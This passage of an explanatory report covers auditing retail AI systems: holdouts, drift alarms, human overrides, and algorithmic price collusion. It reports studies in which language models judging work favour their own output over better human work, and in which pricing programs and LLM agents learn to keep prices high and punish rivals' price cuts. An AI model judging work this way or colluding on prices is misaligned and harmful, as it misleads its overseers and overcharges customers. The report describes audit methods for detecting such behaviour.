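Here σ is the standard deviation across all products, and ρ is the correlation between their results in the two periods. *C* increases as the group gets more extreme, from about 1.40 for the worst fifth to 1.75 for the worst tenth.

Suppose turnover times have a standard deviation of 20 days and a correlation of 0.75 between the periods before and after the policy, and Alibaba had picked the worst tenth of products. Even if the policy had no effect, these products would improve by about 8.8 days and the other 90% would get worse by about 1 day. Difference-in-differences would then show a gain of 9.75 days, slightly more than the reported 9.53.

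Those two figures are invented, and Xie and colleagues don't give the real ones. If Alibaba picked products that had been doing badly for years, ρ would be close to 1 and most of the gain could be real. But turnover times are probably skewed by a few very slow products, and the formula can understate the effect in skewed data. In one of Linden's examples, it predicted an improvement of 3.4 points on a health score, but the actual improvement was 8.3.

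Labor economists call this problem Ashenfelter's dip. People often join a job-training program after their earnings have fallen, and Zhang (2026) explains in *Causal Inference under Dynamic Selection and Latent Heterogeneity* that their recovery then makes the program look better than it is. Comparing the pilot products with equally slow ones outside the pilot may not fix this, because matching on past results can itself cause regression to the mean, according to *Confounding and regression adjustment in difference‐in‐differences studies*. If the pilot products are always slow but their matches were slow for only a month, the matches will recover and make the policy look worse than it is.

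Alibaba could have run a better test by listing the worst 20% of products and giving DeepStock a random half of them, so that both halves regressed to the mean equally. If it had to pick the worst 10%, it could have ranked products by their average over several periods. With the invented figures, averaging four periods would cut the expected improvement from 8.8 days to 2.4, if bad luck in one period is independent of bad luck in the next.

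### The two later results

By April 2025, DeepStock was ordering all international products and most domestic ones, so Alibaba simulated what the incumbent policy would have done with the actual ordering dates and delivery times. Covering nearly all products prevents cherry-picking. But the comparison sets DeepStock's real results against the incumbent's simulated ones, so any error in the simulator counts as a difference between the policies. One simulator at Amazon matched sales well but orders badly. Alibaba could check for such errors by running DeepStock through the same simulator for the same month. If simulated DeepStock held stock a day longer than real DeepStock did, the 1-day gain on international products could come entirely from the simulator.

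The finding of no distinguishable change in stockouts also needs a margin of error. Alibaba's offline test treated each percentage point of stockouts as equivalent to two days. At that rate, a half-point rise in stockouts would cancel the international gain, and a one-point rise would cancel the domestic gain. An auditor needs to know whether the comparison could have detected changes that small.

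The domestic gain was larger partly because the domestic incumbent was cruder than the international one, which searched more thoroughly for the best order and used more computation. Among domestic products, the reduction ranged from about 4 days for the fastest sellers to 0.6 for the slowest, and Xie and colleagues note that a simple average therefore understates the benefit. Alibaba estimates that stock fell by 350 million RMB out of 5 billion, saving about 13.3 million RMB a year in the cost of capital.

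DeepStock's average gain could have fallen from 9.53 days in the pilot to 1 day in April without the system getting worse. The pilot covered products with unusual room for improvement, regression to the mean may have inflated its result, and the method of comparison changed. If a tenth of international products gained 9.53 days and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be 0.95 days, almost exactly what Alibaba found in April. The two results are therefore compatible, but this doesn't show that the pilot figure was right. A company planning a full rollout should base its budget on the April figures.

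The comparison of summers is weaker still. Alibaba chose July and August because they have no major promotions, but suppliers, the range of products and demand could all have changed since 2024. In April, the estimated fall in stock was 7% overall, and international products gained fewer days than domestic ones, so the 20% summer fall for international products probably has other causes as well. The summer figures are better evidence that nothing went badly wrong when Alibaba retrained the network.

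Together, the three results make it likely that DeepStock reduces stock somewhat without greatly increasing stockouts. Keeping a random 5% of products on the incumbent in April would have given much stronger evidence.

### A permanent holdout group

A company can keep such a group after launch as a holdout, to check whether the network is still better than the incumbent in the current market. A trial from last year can't show this. With the same invented standard deviation of 20 days, a holdout of 5,000 products out of 100,000 would detect a gain of 0.8 days about four times in five. With a holdout of 1,000, the gain would have to be 1.8 days for the company to detect it as often, and the gain in the international result was smaller than that.

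A holdout costs the company the savings it would have made on the held-out products. If the whole rollout saves 13.3 million RMB a year, a 5% holdout gives up about 0.7 million. The company also has to keep the old method running, which at Alibaba needed a team of engineers and one or two scientists. Keeping it running also means the company has a working replacement if the network fails.

A holdout also provides cleaner data for retraining. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) studies medical risk scores, where retraining on treated patients can produce the same mistake as the pneumonia model's rule about asthma. The paper shows that with a well-chosen holdout, total costs need to grow only as the two-thirds power of the population, so a population 1,000 times larger has about 100 times the total costs. The problem is worse for prices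 than for stock orders, so a company can also assign some prices at random. The discount trial with 20 million customers kept a small group on random discounts every day.

### Alarms for distribution shift

A holdout takes weeks to reveal a problem, so a company also needs faster warnings of distribution shift. DoorDash tracks the daily distribution of its network's choices and of an input that measures the supply of couriers. A sudden change in the choices may mean the network is behaving differently, and a change in the input may mean market conditions have changed.

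An auditor of DeepStock should monitor the raw inputs as well as the ones the network receives. Alibaba rescales each product's changing inputs relative to that product's history, so a product whose sales have doubled may soon look normal again in the network's inputs.

These charts take little computing, but false alarms take time to investigate. If a company checks 190 inputs every day and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, it will get about 700 a year. Lowering the chance to 1 in 10,000 reduces that to about seven, but lets more small shifts through. Many real shifts, such as the arrival of Christmas, are also harmless. Missing a harmful change is worse than a false alarm, and the charts can't catch every one. If customers start to ignore rain forecasts, the forecasts will look normal while the umbrella orders go wrong. Only outcomes can reveal this, so the company also needs alarms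 on stockouts, leftover stock and errors in its demand forecasts, though these alarms come later.

### Checks after retraining

Retraining can introduce a fault even when the market hasn't changed, but Alibaba's plan to retrain DeepStock every month and a half leaves little time to test each version live. A full ordering cycle, from placing one order to receiving the next, typically takes 9 to 14 days, which is up to nearly a third of the time before the next retraining.

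An easier first step is to give the old and new versions the same current data and compare their orders before sending either. This takes some computing and a few hours of a planner's time to review the largest differences. The comparison can reveal an obvious error, such as an order for 5,000 umbrellas, but it can't show whether ordering 120 is better than ordering 90.

The company can then replay both versions on recent weeks that the new one did not train on. If Alibaba held back the last two weeks of its 90-day window for this test, the new network's training would leave out the most recent data. Retraining it on all 90 days would fix this but produce a version that nobody had tested.

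Finally, the company can have the new version order a random 10% of products for one cycle while the old version orders the rest. This delays any improvement for the other 90% by up to two weeks, and one cycle is long enough to detect only large faults. To detect smaller ones, the company has to rely on the holdout. That evidence covers several versions at once, so a slightly bad version could be replaced before anyone noticed its faults.

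## What human reviewers add when they can override the system

Trials and holdouts take weeks to expose a fault, but a planner who notices an order for 5,000 umbrellas can stop it the same day. Many companies therefore let staff override the system. But reviewers don't know the patterns the system has learned, so they may reject a good decision because it looks odd. Two retailers measured how much overrides help by ignoring some of them at random and comparing the results.

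### Car parts that the software wanted to drop

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at an American chain that sells replacement car parts. The chain's software forecast demand for each part in each store, using data such as local car registrations and the weather, and flagged weak sellers for removal. The company's buyers overrode more than half of these recommendations and kept the parts. For 12 months, the company followed the buyers' decisions in most stores and the software's recommendations in a random selection of the others.

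The buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They raised it for parts in their growth stage, which were new to the market, by more than 23% according to George Mason University, where Kushwaha teaches. The overall result was negative because the great majority of parts were mature or in decline. The evidence for the gain on new parts is stronger than the evidence for the average loss. The gain passes a strict statistical test in every one of the study's robustness checks, while in most of them the loss passes only a lenient one.

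A new part has no sales history for the software to learn from. Manufacturers, however, see early demand that the chain can't, because owners of cars under warranty get parts through dealers, who buy them from the original manufacturer. The buyers said in interviews that they often talked to manufacturers about this demand. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. The experiment also covered only one kind of override, keeping a part that the software had flagged for removal.

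AICPA & CIMA's *AI or human decisions* (2024) summarizes a study of stock planning at an American car-parts retailer that had similar findings. Overrides worked best when there was little historical data or the market was unusually unpredictable. Generalists such as sales managers made better overrides than inventory-planning specialists, apparently because they heard more from the independent store owners. Seniority and length of service made no difference. A company that picks reviewers for their planning expertise may therefore be choosing people whose knowledge largely overlaps with the information the software already uses.

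### How Zalando sets and overrides prices

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens et al., 2024) describes two larger trials run by the fashion retailer Zalando. Zalando's software reprices products weekly, separately for each country. It forecasts demand at 15 discount levels from 0% to 70%, then chooses the one that should earn the most profit while meeting a revenue target. Guardrails limit how far a price can move in a week. The software's price takes effect unless someone intervenes.

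Category managers, who each follow one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override the software on products where they think they can set a better price. They can only lower a price, and they give a product the same discount in every country. Pricing managers then approve or reject the changes in batches that can contain thousands of products. They check whether the overall level of discounts suits their country, not whether individual prices are right. At the time of the study, overrides accounted for about 7% of daily prices, 15% of revenue and 7% of profits.

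To limit the commercial risk, the first trial blocked only overrides that Zalando expected to do badly. The company predicted the profit margin at the software's price and at the manager's price, ranked the overrides by the difference, and included only the worst half in the trial, which covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries. Like Airbnb, Zalando grouped similar products into clusters to limit interference. It then blocked the overrides in a random half of the clusters for 15 days. The category managers didn't know about the trial.

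The second trial ran for 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. This time Zalando blocked every override in the treatment group, good or bad. The table shows the results, with an asterisk marking any that chance could easily explain.

| | First trial: worst-ranked half | Second trial: all overridden products | Second trial: lower-ranked half | Second trial: higher-ranked half | Second trial: whole range |
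|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | +36% | +15% | +15% | +15% | −0.3% |
| Sales | −65% | −39% | −27% | −50% | −5.5% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% | −21% | −51% | −3.7%* |
| Profit | +237% | −13%* | +10.5%* | −32% | −3.6%* |

(Huelden and colleagues give the first price rise as 30%, but their logarithmic estimate of 0.305 works out at 36%.)

Blocking the worst-ranked overrides clearly raised profit in the first trial. One likely reason is that a single discount for all countries ignores differences in demand between them. The software's prices varied more between countries than the managers' did. In the second trial, blocking all overrides cut revenue from the affected products by 38% and had no significant effect on profit. But the plausible range for the change in profit runs from a 29% fall to a 4% rise, so the overrides may well have been worthwhile overall, and those in the higher-ranked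 half clearly were.

The 237% needs some caution. When Huelden and colleagues split the first trial's products into two halves by predicted quality, one half would have made a loss with the overrides in place. The starting profit was therefore small, which makes the percentage large. Two weeks is also a short time to judge a markdown. Category managers often cut prices to clear excess stock, and the cost of failing to clear it comes at the end of the season. Sales fell 65%, so much more stock was left to clear.

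### When the company's own model grades the objections

Huelden and colleagues suggest using the ranking as a filter that would block overrides the company's model predicts will do badly and allow the rest. The filter needs no new software and, on average, it identified the right ones to block. But because the predictions come from the company's own model, reviewers could overrule the model only when its predictions also favored the override.

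The software chooses the price with the best forecast result, but only within constraints that a manager may break, so an override can still pass. If the guardrails allow only a small price cut this week and a large one has the better forecast, a manager's large cut will get a good score. In such cases the manager mainly contributes the authority to exceed the limits. Huelden and colleagues believe these cases explain much of the difference in quality.

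The filter will tend to reject an override based on information the model lacks. Suppose an umbrella costs the shop 8, and the model predicts sales of 100 at a price of 20 or 130 at 16. The predicted profits are 1,200 and 1,040, so cutting the price to 16 appears to lose 160. But the manager has just seen a rival across the street cut its price to 16, and expects to sell only 50 umbrellas at 20. If the manager is right, keeping the price at 20 would earn 600 and cutting it to 16 would earn 1,040. The filter would block the cut even though it would raise profit by 440.

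The trials measured real sales and profits, so they weren't circular. They show that the ranking is informative on average, but they can't rule out valuable overrides in the lower half, where a few excellent ones could be hidden among many poor ones. A company that adopts the filter should therefore let through a random share of the rejected overrides and keep measuring their results. Those results will matter most when the market has changed and the model is wrong about everything in the same way.

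### Information and surprise

A small calculation shows when a disagreement should change a decision. Suppose the network's umbrella orders are typically off by 10 units and a buyer's own estimates by 20, with unrelated errors. The network orders 120 and the buyer would have ordered 70. The best compromise is

network's order + *w* × (buyer's estimate − network's order)

where

*w* = (network's typical error)² / [(network's typical error)² + (buyer's typical error)²]

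Here *w* is 100 / 500 = 0.2, so the best order is 110. On average, the network's error accounts for 10 units of the 50-unit gap and the buyer's error for the other 40. Ignoring the buyer loses a little information, but replacing 120 with 70 does much more harm. For a newly launched umbrella, the network might typically be off by 40 units, which would make *w* 0.8 and the best order 80. The car-parts buyers' results fit this pattern.

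The formula assumes that the two errors are unrelated. If the buyer has looked only at sales figures that the network also receives, and the network uses them well, the buyer's disagreement adds almost no new information and *w* should be close to zero. Thinking "that seems like a lot of umbrellas" only expresses surprise, which is a poor reason to override a system that the company bought to find patterns nobody knew. The buyer has a better reason if they know something the network doesn't, such as that the shop will be closed for repairs from Thursday.

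An experienced buyer may be responding to a real cue that they cannot explain, like the nurses who detected infections before they could say how. A company that accepts only overrides with a stated reason will lose some of this knowledge. It can instead accept unexplained overrides, record that the buyer gave no reason, and see how they turn out.

Overrides can also follow from habit. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied seven clearance sales at the fashion chain Zara, where software recommended markdowns that managers could ignore. In a 2008 pilot, the software had raised revenue by almost 6%. After the full launch in 2010, managers kept to their old rule of thumb of watching how soon the stock would run out and merging price categories to have fewer prices to set. In countries where Zara owned the stores, managers were 2.3% more likely to depart from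 the recommendation for each extra week needed to sell the stock. For each extra price they had to set, they were 6.8% more likely to depart from it, and their departures were 22.6% larger.

Whether a price is right doesn't depend on how many other prices are on the manager's list, so overrides that increase with the length of the list probably contain little information. An auditor can look for the same pattern in any override log. In *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), store managers similarly disregarded timing when they delayed orders that the software recommended and rushed to place orders that it didn't.

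Showing Zara's franchise managers the revenue measure that the software was maximizing had no significant effect by itself on how often they followed its recommendations. When Zara added a reference point that made the number easier to interpret, the share of recommendations they followed rose by 9.5 percentage points, from 46.4%. This helps if the recommendations are good, but the same change would also make people follow a faulty system more often.

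Even correct information can lead to a bad override if the reviewer misjudges how others will respond. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *AI vs. Human Buyers*, compared Alibaba's buyers with an earlier ordering system whose decisions were final. The system had lower stockout rates while holding less stock. Chicago Booth's *When Retail Buyers Panic, A.I. Keeps Calm* explains that, during the pandemic disruption, the products that buyers managed had larger orders but sold out more often. The buyers knew that goods were scarce and ordered more, but large orders took longer to arrive. One version of the system had learned how suppliers respond to a large order.

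That comparison was between two ways of ordering, so it doesn't measure what a buyer would add by correcting the system. In response, Alibaba gave all slow-moving products to the system and left buyers to concentrate on the top sellers. People also continued to talk to suppliers, who may share inside information, and to coordinate promotions with other departments.

### A cap set by someone who knows less

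A reviewer can help without knowing the right answer, as long as they can recognize a wrong one. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, analyze a simple form of override in which a person sets a cap and the software's decision stands unless it exceeds the cap:

final decision = min(software's decision, human cap)

In one example, software recommends a gasoline price of $5.10 a gallon, but the station manager won't go above $5.00 because the station around the corner charges $4.80. This cap moves the price closer to the best price if that is $4.95, but further from it if that is $5.15.

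A human cap on the software's decision can only help if it lies above the best decision, but can do harm if it lies below. As the software gets more data and its decisions approach the best one, a good cap has less to correct, while a cap that is too low keeps doing the same damage. Ningyuan Chen and colleagues therefore find that a human cap usually adds nothing when the software keeps improving with data and the person doesn't.

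They identify three exceptions in which more data won't fix the software's fault. The software may lack information about the market, such as a competitor's prices. It may be built on the wrong kind of relationship, for example that demand falls in a straight line as the price rises. Or its data may contain errors. In each case a crude rule can help because it doesn't share the fault. For example, a manager who remembers which past price earned the most doesn't have to assume that demand falls in a straight line.

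Uninformed reviewers are most useful for catching data errors. Chen and colleagues mention a study of a child-maltreatment hotline in which a technical fault sometimes gave the risk-scoring software incorrect inputs. Staff were more likely to override the score when it was wrong. Reviewers also don't need to understand a pricing network to object to the two automatic-pricing failures that Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca recall, one that put a textbook on sale for $23 million and another that priced thousands of products at a penny.

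Human control may also affect other companies' customers. In an experiment, *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) found that people's choices about delegation can reduce pricing algorithms' tendency to raise market prices.

### Reviewers who stop checking

Reviewers can also intervene too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite earlier experiments in which people preferred a computer's advice even when it was wrong. At Zara, when the list of prices was longer, franchise managers showed a weak tendency to follow the software more often, while managers of company-owned stores followed it less often. This means the franchise managers followed the software because they were busy, though doing so may have been sensible given its quality.

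Some review procedures make real checking impossible. A planner who spends two minutes on each order can review 240 in an eight-hour day. At that rate, reviewing a million SKU-warehouse combinations once would take more than 4,000 working days. Zalando's pricing managers approve thousands of products at once, so they can only confirm that the total is reasonable. An auditor who reads that "a human approves every price" should ask how long the approval takes.

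Loss of skill is harder to document, and field measurements from retailing are scarce. But there is reason to expect it, because buyers who stop placing orders lose the practice and feedback that intuition depends on. At Alibaba, buyers have handed the ordering of slow-moving products entirely to the system, so in a few years the company may have nobody with recent experience of ordering them, even if buyers are still formally able to override it. In a theoretical model that Chen and colleagues describe, someone who can overrule a machine but never deliberately tests it may never learn whether their own judgment or the machine's is better.

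In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) are more hopeful about reviewers. Writing mainly about the military, they argue that good judgment can make up for some of a system's opacity. An operator can get to know a system much as a handler gets to know an animal, learning when it is reliable and which signs suggest it is near its limits. They treat judgment as a finite resource that tiredness and overload use up. They say a commander should use an opaque system only when doing without it would exhaust the judgment needed for other decisions, and that people who can't assess their own limits shouldn't have access to such systems.

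The idea that reviewers' judgment runs out fits what happened at Zara and is a good argument for sending them a few well-chosen cases instead of everything. Other parts of Wood and Rebera's argument are weaker. They reason that if human sensitivity to a situation could be codified, someone could program it into the machine. But networks already learn from examples to imitate judgments that nobody has codified, so a skill that can't be written down isn't necessarily beyond a machine. Wood and Rebera also rely on reviewers to sense how much judgment they have left, although Kahneman and Klein found that people are poor at sensing which of their intuitions are sound. Reviewers also need time to get to know a system, and retraining as frequent as DeepStock's may not allow it.

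Wood and Rebera offer no measurements, so their proposal is best treated as a hypothesis. A company could test it by checking whether reviewers who have worked with a system for a year make better overrides than new reviewers do.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model doesn't get tired and could read all million orders, but its judgment in reviewing them is doubtful, at least where the criteria are hard to state. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers had scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test used only 92 pairs of proposals, on which the scores were far apart and the researchers felt confident. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another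 researcher.

With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, so 60% is hard to tell from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol are among the leaders on general tests of AI agents, yet both scored near chance. But research proposals are very different from umbrella orders, so the figure may not carry over.

A second problem is that a model may favor its own work. The research group Epoch AI gives models the kind of work its own staff do, including graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. A retailer that asked a language model to set prices and then rule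 on a manager's objections would have a biased judge as well as Zalando's circularity.

The company can reduce the bias by using a different model as the reviewer and hiding which price came from the machine. It should also give the reviewer information that the first system lacks, because the rule about information and surprise applies to models as much as to people. For example, a model that reads suppliers' emails may detect a factory closure before shipments stop, while an ordering network can detect it only afterward.

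### Logging and scoring overrides

To learn whether its reviewers help, a company has to record more than the final order. For each case the log should contain:

- the system's decision and the reviewer's, both with a time stamp from before the outcome;
- the version of the system and the inputs it received;
- the reviewer's reason, marked as a new fact, a suspected data error or a hunch;
- whether the company applied the override;
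- cases that the reviewer examined and left alone, since these are decisions too.

The basic score is the cost of the system's decision minus the cost of the override. Suppose the system sets a stock target of 120 umbrellas and a buyer lowers it to 80. Each missed sale costs 9 and each leftover umbrella costs 1.

| Demand | Cost with 120 | Cost with 80 | Score of the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 50 | 10 | +40 |
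| 100 | 20 | 180 | −160 |
| 130 | 90 | 450 | −360 |

With 80 in stock, the company sells 80 umbrellas in both of the last two rows, so it can't tell them apart, and the score could be anything from +40 to −360. An override in the other direction, from 80 up to 120, doesn't have this problem, because the score depends only on demand between 80 and 120, and sales from a stock of 120 show all of that demand. An analyst who drops the sold-out weeks will therefore make buyers who cut orders look better than they are.

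Randomly refusing some overrides solves this, and it is the only good way to score price overrides, because the company never sees what would have sold at the other price. The company applies, say, 80% of overrides and follows the system in the rest. Staff should know that this happens but not which cases it affects. Some overrides, such as those for a recalled product, must always go through. If profit per case has a standard deviation of 100, the company needs about 1,200 overrides to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an average gain of 20. One buyer may take years to make that many, so scoring kinds of override is more realistic than scoring individual people. Useful groupings include new versus established products, price increases versus cuts, and the type of reason given for the override.

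On a small random sample of cases, reviewers should write down their own number before they see the system's. This keeps them in practice and reveals their typical error, which the company needs to calculate *w*. The company can then combine the two numbers instead of choosing between them. Chen and colleagues describe research on predicting the length of surgery that recommends giving the algorithm the person's adjustment as an input, so that it can learn how much weight the adjustment deserves.

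A company can test whether reviewers are still paying attention by inserting wrong orders into the queue, blocking them from reaching a supplier, and counting how many each reviewer catches. Suppose a reviewer catches 19 of 20 orders that are ten times too large and 3 of 20 that are 30% too large, but also objects to 2 of 20 correct ones. That reviewer reliably catches gross errors, but does hardly better on the 30% errors than they would by objecting at random.

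## Harms that good results can hide

A reviewer can catch an order that is ten times too large, but some harms don't look like errors. A pricing network may raise profit by overcharging customers. A system may serve one group of customers worse than another, slowly corrupt the data it will later learn from, or fail badly in a situation that hasn't come up yet. The company's own measures can look good in all these cases, so an auditor needs to test for each harm directly.

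### Programs that learn to keep prices high

Sellers collude when they hold prices above the competitive level and punish anyone who charges less. People usually have to talk to arrange this, which leaves evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested whether pricing programs could collude without communicating.

They simulated two competing firms, each with its own program. A program chose among 15 prices, remembered only the two prices from the previous period, and tried to maximize its own long-run profit. It used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table of how well each price has worked in each situation. The competitive price in this market is about 1.47, and a monopolist would charge about 1.93. The researchers measured

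profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

which is 0 under competition and 1 under perfect collusion. Across a wide range of settings, the gain was between 70% and 90%. In one typical setting it was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

The programs learned slowly. A typical session took 850,000 periods to settle, or more than 2,300 years at one price a day. But prices started to rise much earlier, and a company can train a program in a simulator before using it. The experiment shows that such collusion is possible, but it doesn't show that it is common.

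In an ordinary live trial, the extra profit would count as a success. The harm falls on customers, so no measure of the seller's profit includes it.

### Forcing one seller to cut its price

High prices might only mean that the programs had failed to discover undercutting. To find out, Calvano and colleagues used a test that an auditor can copy:

1. Let the two programs settle on their prices.
2. Force one of them to charge less for a single period.
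3. Return control to its learned rule and record both prices for the next 15 or so periods.
4. Compare the forced seller's profit, counting later periods slightly less, with what it would have earned without the cut.

When both programs had been charging 1.78 and one was forced to cut its price, the other lowered its own by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Prices usually returned to the old level after five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time and typically cost the program that made it 3% to 4% of its profit. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

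Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test on 1,024 pairs of programs and found the same pattern. They then forced one program to raise its price, which a cartel would have little reason to punish, and the rival still dropped its price in 960 of the pairs. In 89% of pairs, every possible combination of prices led back to the same resting point, so any disturbance would have looked like punishment followed by forgiveness.

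They also calculated the best possible response to each partner, which could involve a series of price changes and which the programs had never tried. It would have raised profit by 17.5% on average, or by 10.4% in a small group of pairs trained until they were stable, as in the original study.

Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that a system drifting back to its resting point would not explain why both prices first fell further after a small cut. That argument is weaker now that a price rise has been found to have a similar effect. Customers pay the same high prices whichever explanation for them is correct.

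The cause of the collusion affects the remedy. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired pricing programs that had not trained together, prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. A new competitor or a retrained rival might break up this kind of collusion, at least until the programs learn to coordinate prices again.

An auditor should force a price rise as well as a cut, and test the pricing program against unfamiliar rivals. In a real market, a forced cut alone gives even weaker evidence of collusion, because a shop that matches its rival's lower price may just be competing. The response is more suspicious if both prices then rise again and the cut never had a chance to be profitable.

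An auditor can also test which price a frozen policy would set after every combination of past prices, and map the results. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) found that certain features of such maps, including how many paths run through one point, were strongly correlated with collusive profits. This method requires no price history or estimate of demand. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) found that an audit based on pricing data could miss high prices if the regulator knew very little about the seller's costs. A company's own auditor has an advantage over the regulator because it knows those costs.

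### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market is *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), which studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Nobody had published a list of the stations that used it, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in behavior, such as more price changes per day or faster responses to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two such changes came within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test.

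Stations that adopt the software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. The study therefore predicted each station's adoption from adoption by other stations of the same brand, because a brand's headquarters may encourage its stations to use the software for reasons that have little to do with local conditions.

Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), put the average rise in margins at about 15% in a shorter article with the same main title. According to the published study, stations with no local competitor gained nothing. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software, and Clark and Ershov put that increase at almost 40%. If the software had only been better at predicting demand, it should have helped isolated stations too.

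After every station in a market had adopted pricing software, the stations matched one another's price cuts faster but matched increases no faster than before. This is consistent with punishing rivals for cutting prices, but also with ordinary price matching. The study had no data on which software each station used, so it can't show whether independent programs had learned to keep prices high or one supplier's product was setting prices for competitors.

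### Language models as price setters

A language model can set prices without long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two models in a market like Calvano's and told each, in everyday language, to maximize long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion, and the models could communicate only through their prices. Within 300 periods, prices were well above the competitive level. The main experiment used GPT-4, and the 2026 version of the paper reports the same result with GPT-5.2.

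Small changes in the wording of the instructions made a large difference. One set repeated that the model should focus on long-run profit, and the two models together earned nearly as much as a monopolist. Another set mentioned that a lower price can sell more units, and prices were lower, though still above the competitive level.

The models kept written notes from one period to the next, and some of these warned against starting a price war. Fish and colleagues tested whether the notes had any effect by rewinding the simulation, replacing a model's notes with such a warning and running the simulation again. The model then set higher prices. The notes influenced the price here, so an auditor has reason to read them, even though written reasoning often fails to reflect how a model reached its answer.

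The size of the effect varies by model. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the profit-focused instructions, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% exceeded the monopoly price. With the other instructions, the average price was slightly below the competitive level. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient copies of GPT-5-mini raised prices by 57% and two patient copies of DeepSeek-R1 raised them by 22%, while short-sighted copies lowered them.

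Using different models does not reliably prevent collusion, according to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026). Tuning the models' instructions for profit can make it worse. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), models with tuned instructions kept prices high more steadily, including in new markets similar to those used for tuning. A company that tunes its pricing model's instructions for profit may therefore cause collusion without intending to.

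Garra also tested three remedies. A warning in the instructions lowered prices, but not to the competitive level. Prices came close to that level when Garra deducted the damages a firm could expect to pay if regulators caught it. Adding a third seller that set its prices at random worked best. Telling a model not to collude is thus a weak safeguard, and the company should measure the resulting prices.

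### When people can choose whether to delegate

People may not use a collusive program in the way that keeps prices high. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, 300 participants played a series of five pricing games with a monopoly price of 4. Some could hand all their decisions in a game to a program that charged 4 when it played against itself. Others could take the program's suggestions and override them, and a control group had no program. Depending on the game and the group, between 45% and 86% of those offered the program used it.

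In the first game, full delegation led to higher prices than in the control group. But by the last game, the average price was about 3.1 in the control group, 2.7 with full delegation and 2.2 with suggestions. Often only one of the two sellers used the program, and people undercut it or ignored its advice. The program then punished them with a low price, and people didn't learn to return to the high price.

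Although people can disrupt collusion by going against a program, they can also collude without knowing it when they follow one. In *Individualized Algorithmic Advice as a Strategic Signal on Competitive Markets*, Rebholz, Uphoff and colleagues (2025) gave some of their 129 participants advice with an undisclosed bias toward producing less. These participants kept output low and earned more than competition would allow.

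### RealPage and the law

The most prominent American case involves a different mechanism, in which a shared software supplier allegedly links competitors. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to many competing landlords. Renters and governments accused it of using the landlords' private data to coordinate rent increases.

The renters' case ended in a settlement, which a federal court approved in the fall of 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settling defendants deny all wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who is right, according to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The case therefore leaves open whether the software raised rents unlawfully.

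RealPage also settled with the US Justice Department in November 2025. It agreed to stop using competitors' private data when recommending rents, to train its models on private data only if the data is at least 12 months old, and to accept a monitor. Some cases continue. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* describes a group of states that want to continue theirs, and its *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has canceled the March 2027 trial date in the District of Columbia's suit.

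Limits on data may not always lower prices. Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing*, simulated sellers whose pricing programs did or did not receive information about current demand. The sellers earned more without the information when their programs gave enough weight to future profit. The simulation was simple and had only two sellers, so it is a reason to measure the effect of such limits, not to reject them. Pricing software can also benefit customers. Fisher (2025), of the American Antitrust Institute, notes evidence that it makes rents respond faster to the market, which can lower them in a downturn.

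Federal cases rest mainly on the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Two programs that learn to keep prices high independently have made no agreement, so this law may not reach them. Several states and cities have added rules of their own. These are the main ones in New York and California:

| Law | In force since | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| New York's law on rent-setting software | December 2025 | Bans software that coordinates rents by collecting and analyzing data from several landlords |
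| California's AB 325 | January 2026 | Bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, or coercing others to adopt its prices, in any industry |
| New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act | November 2025 | Requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm used their personal data to set a price |

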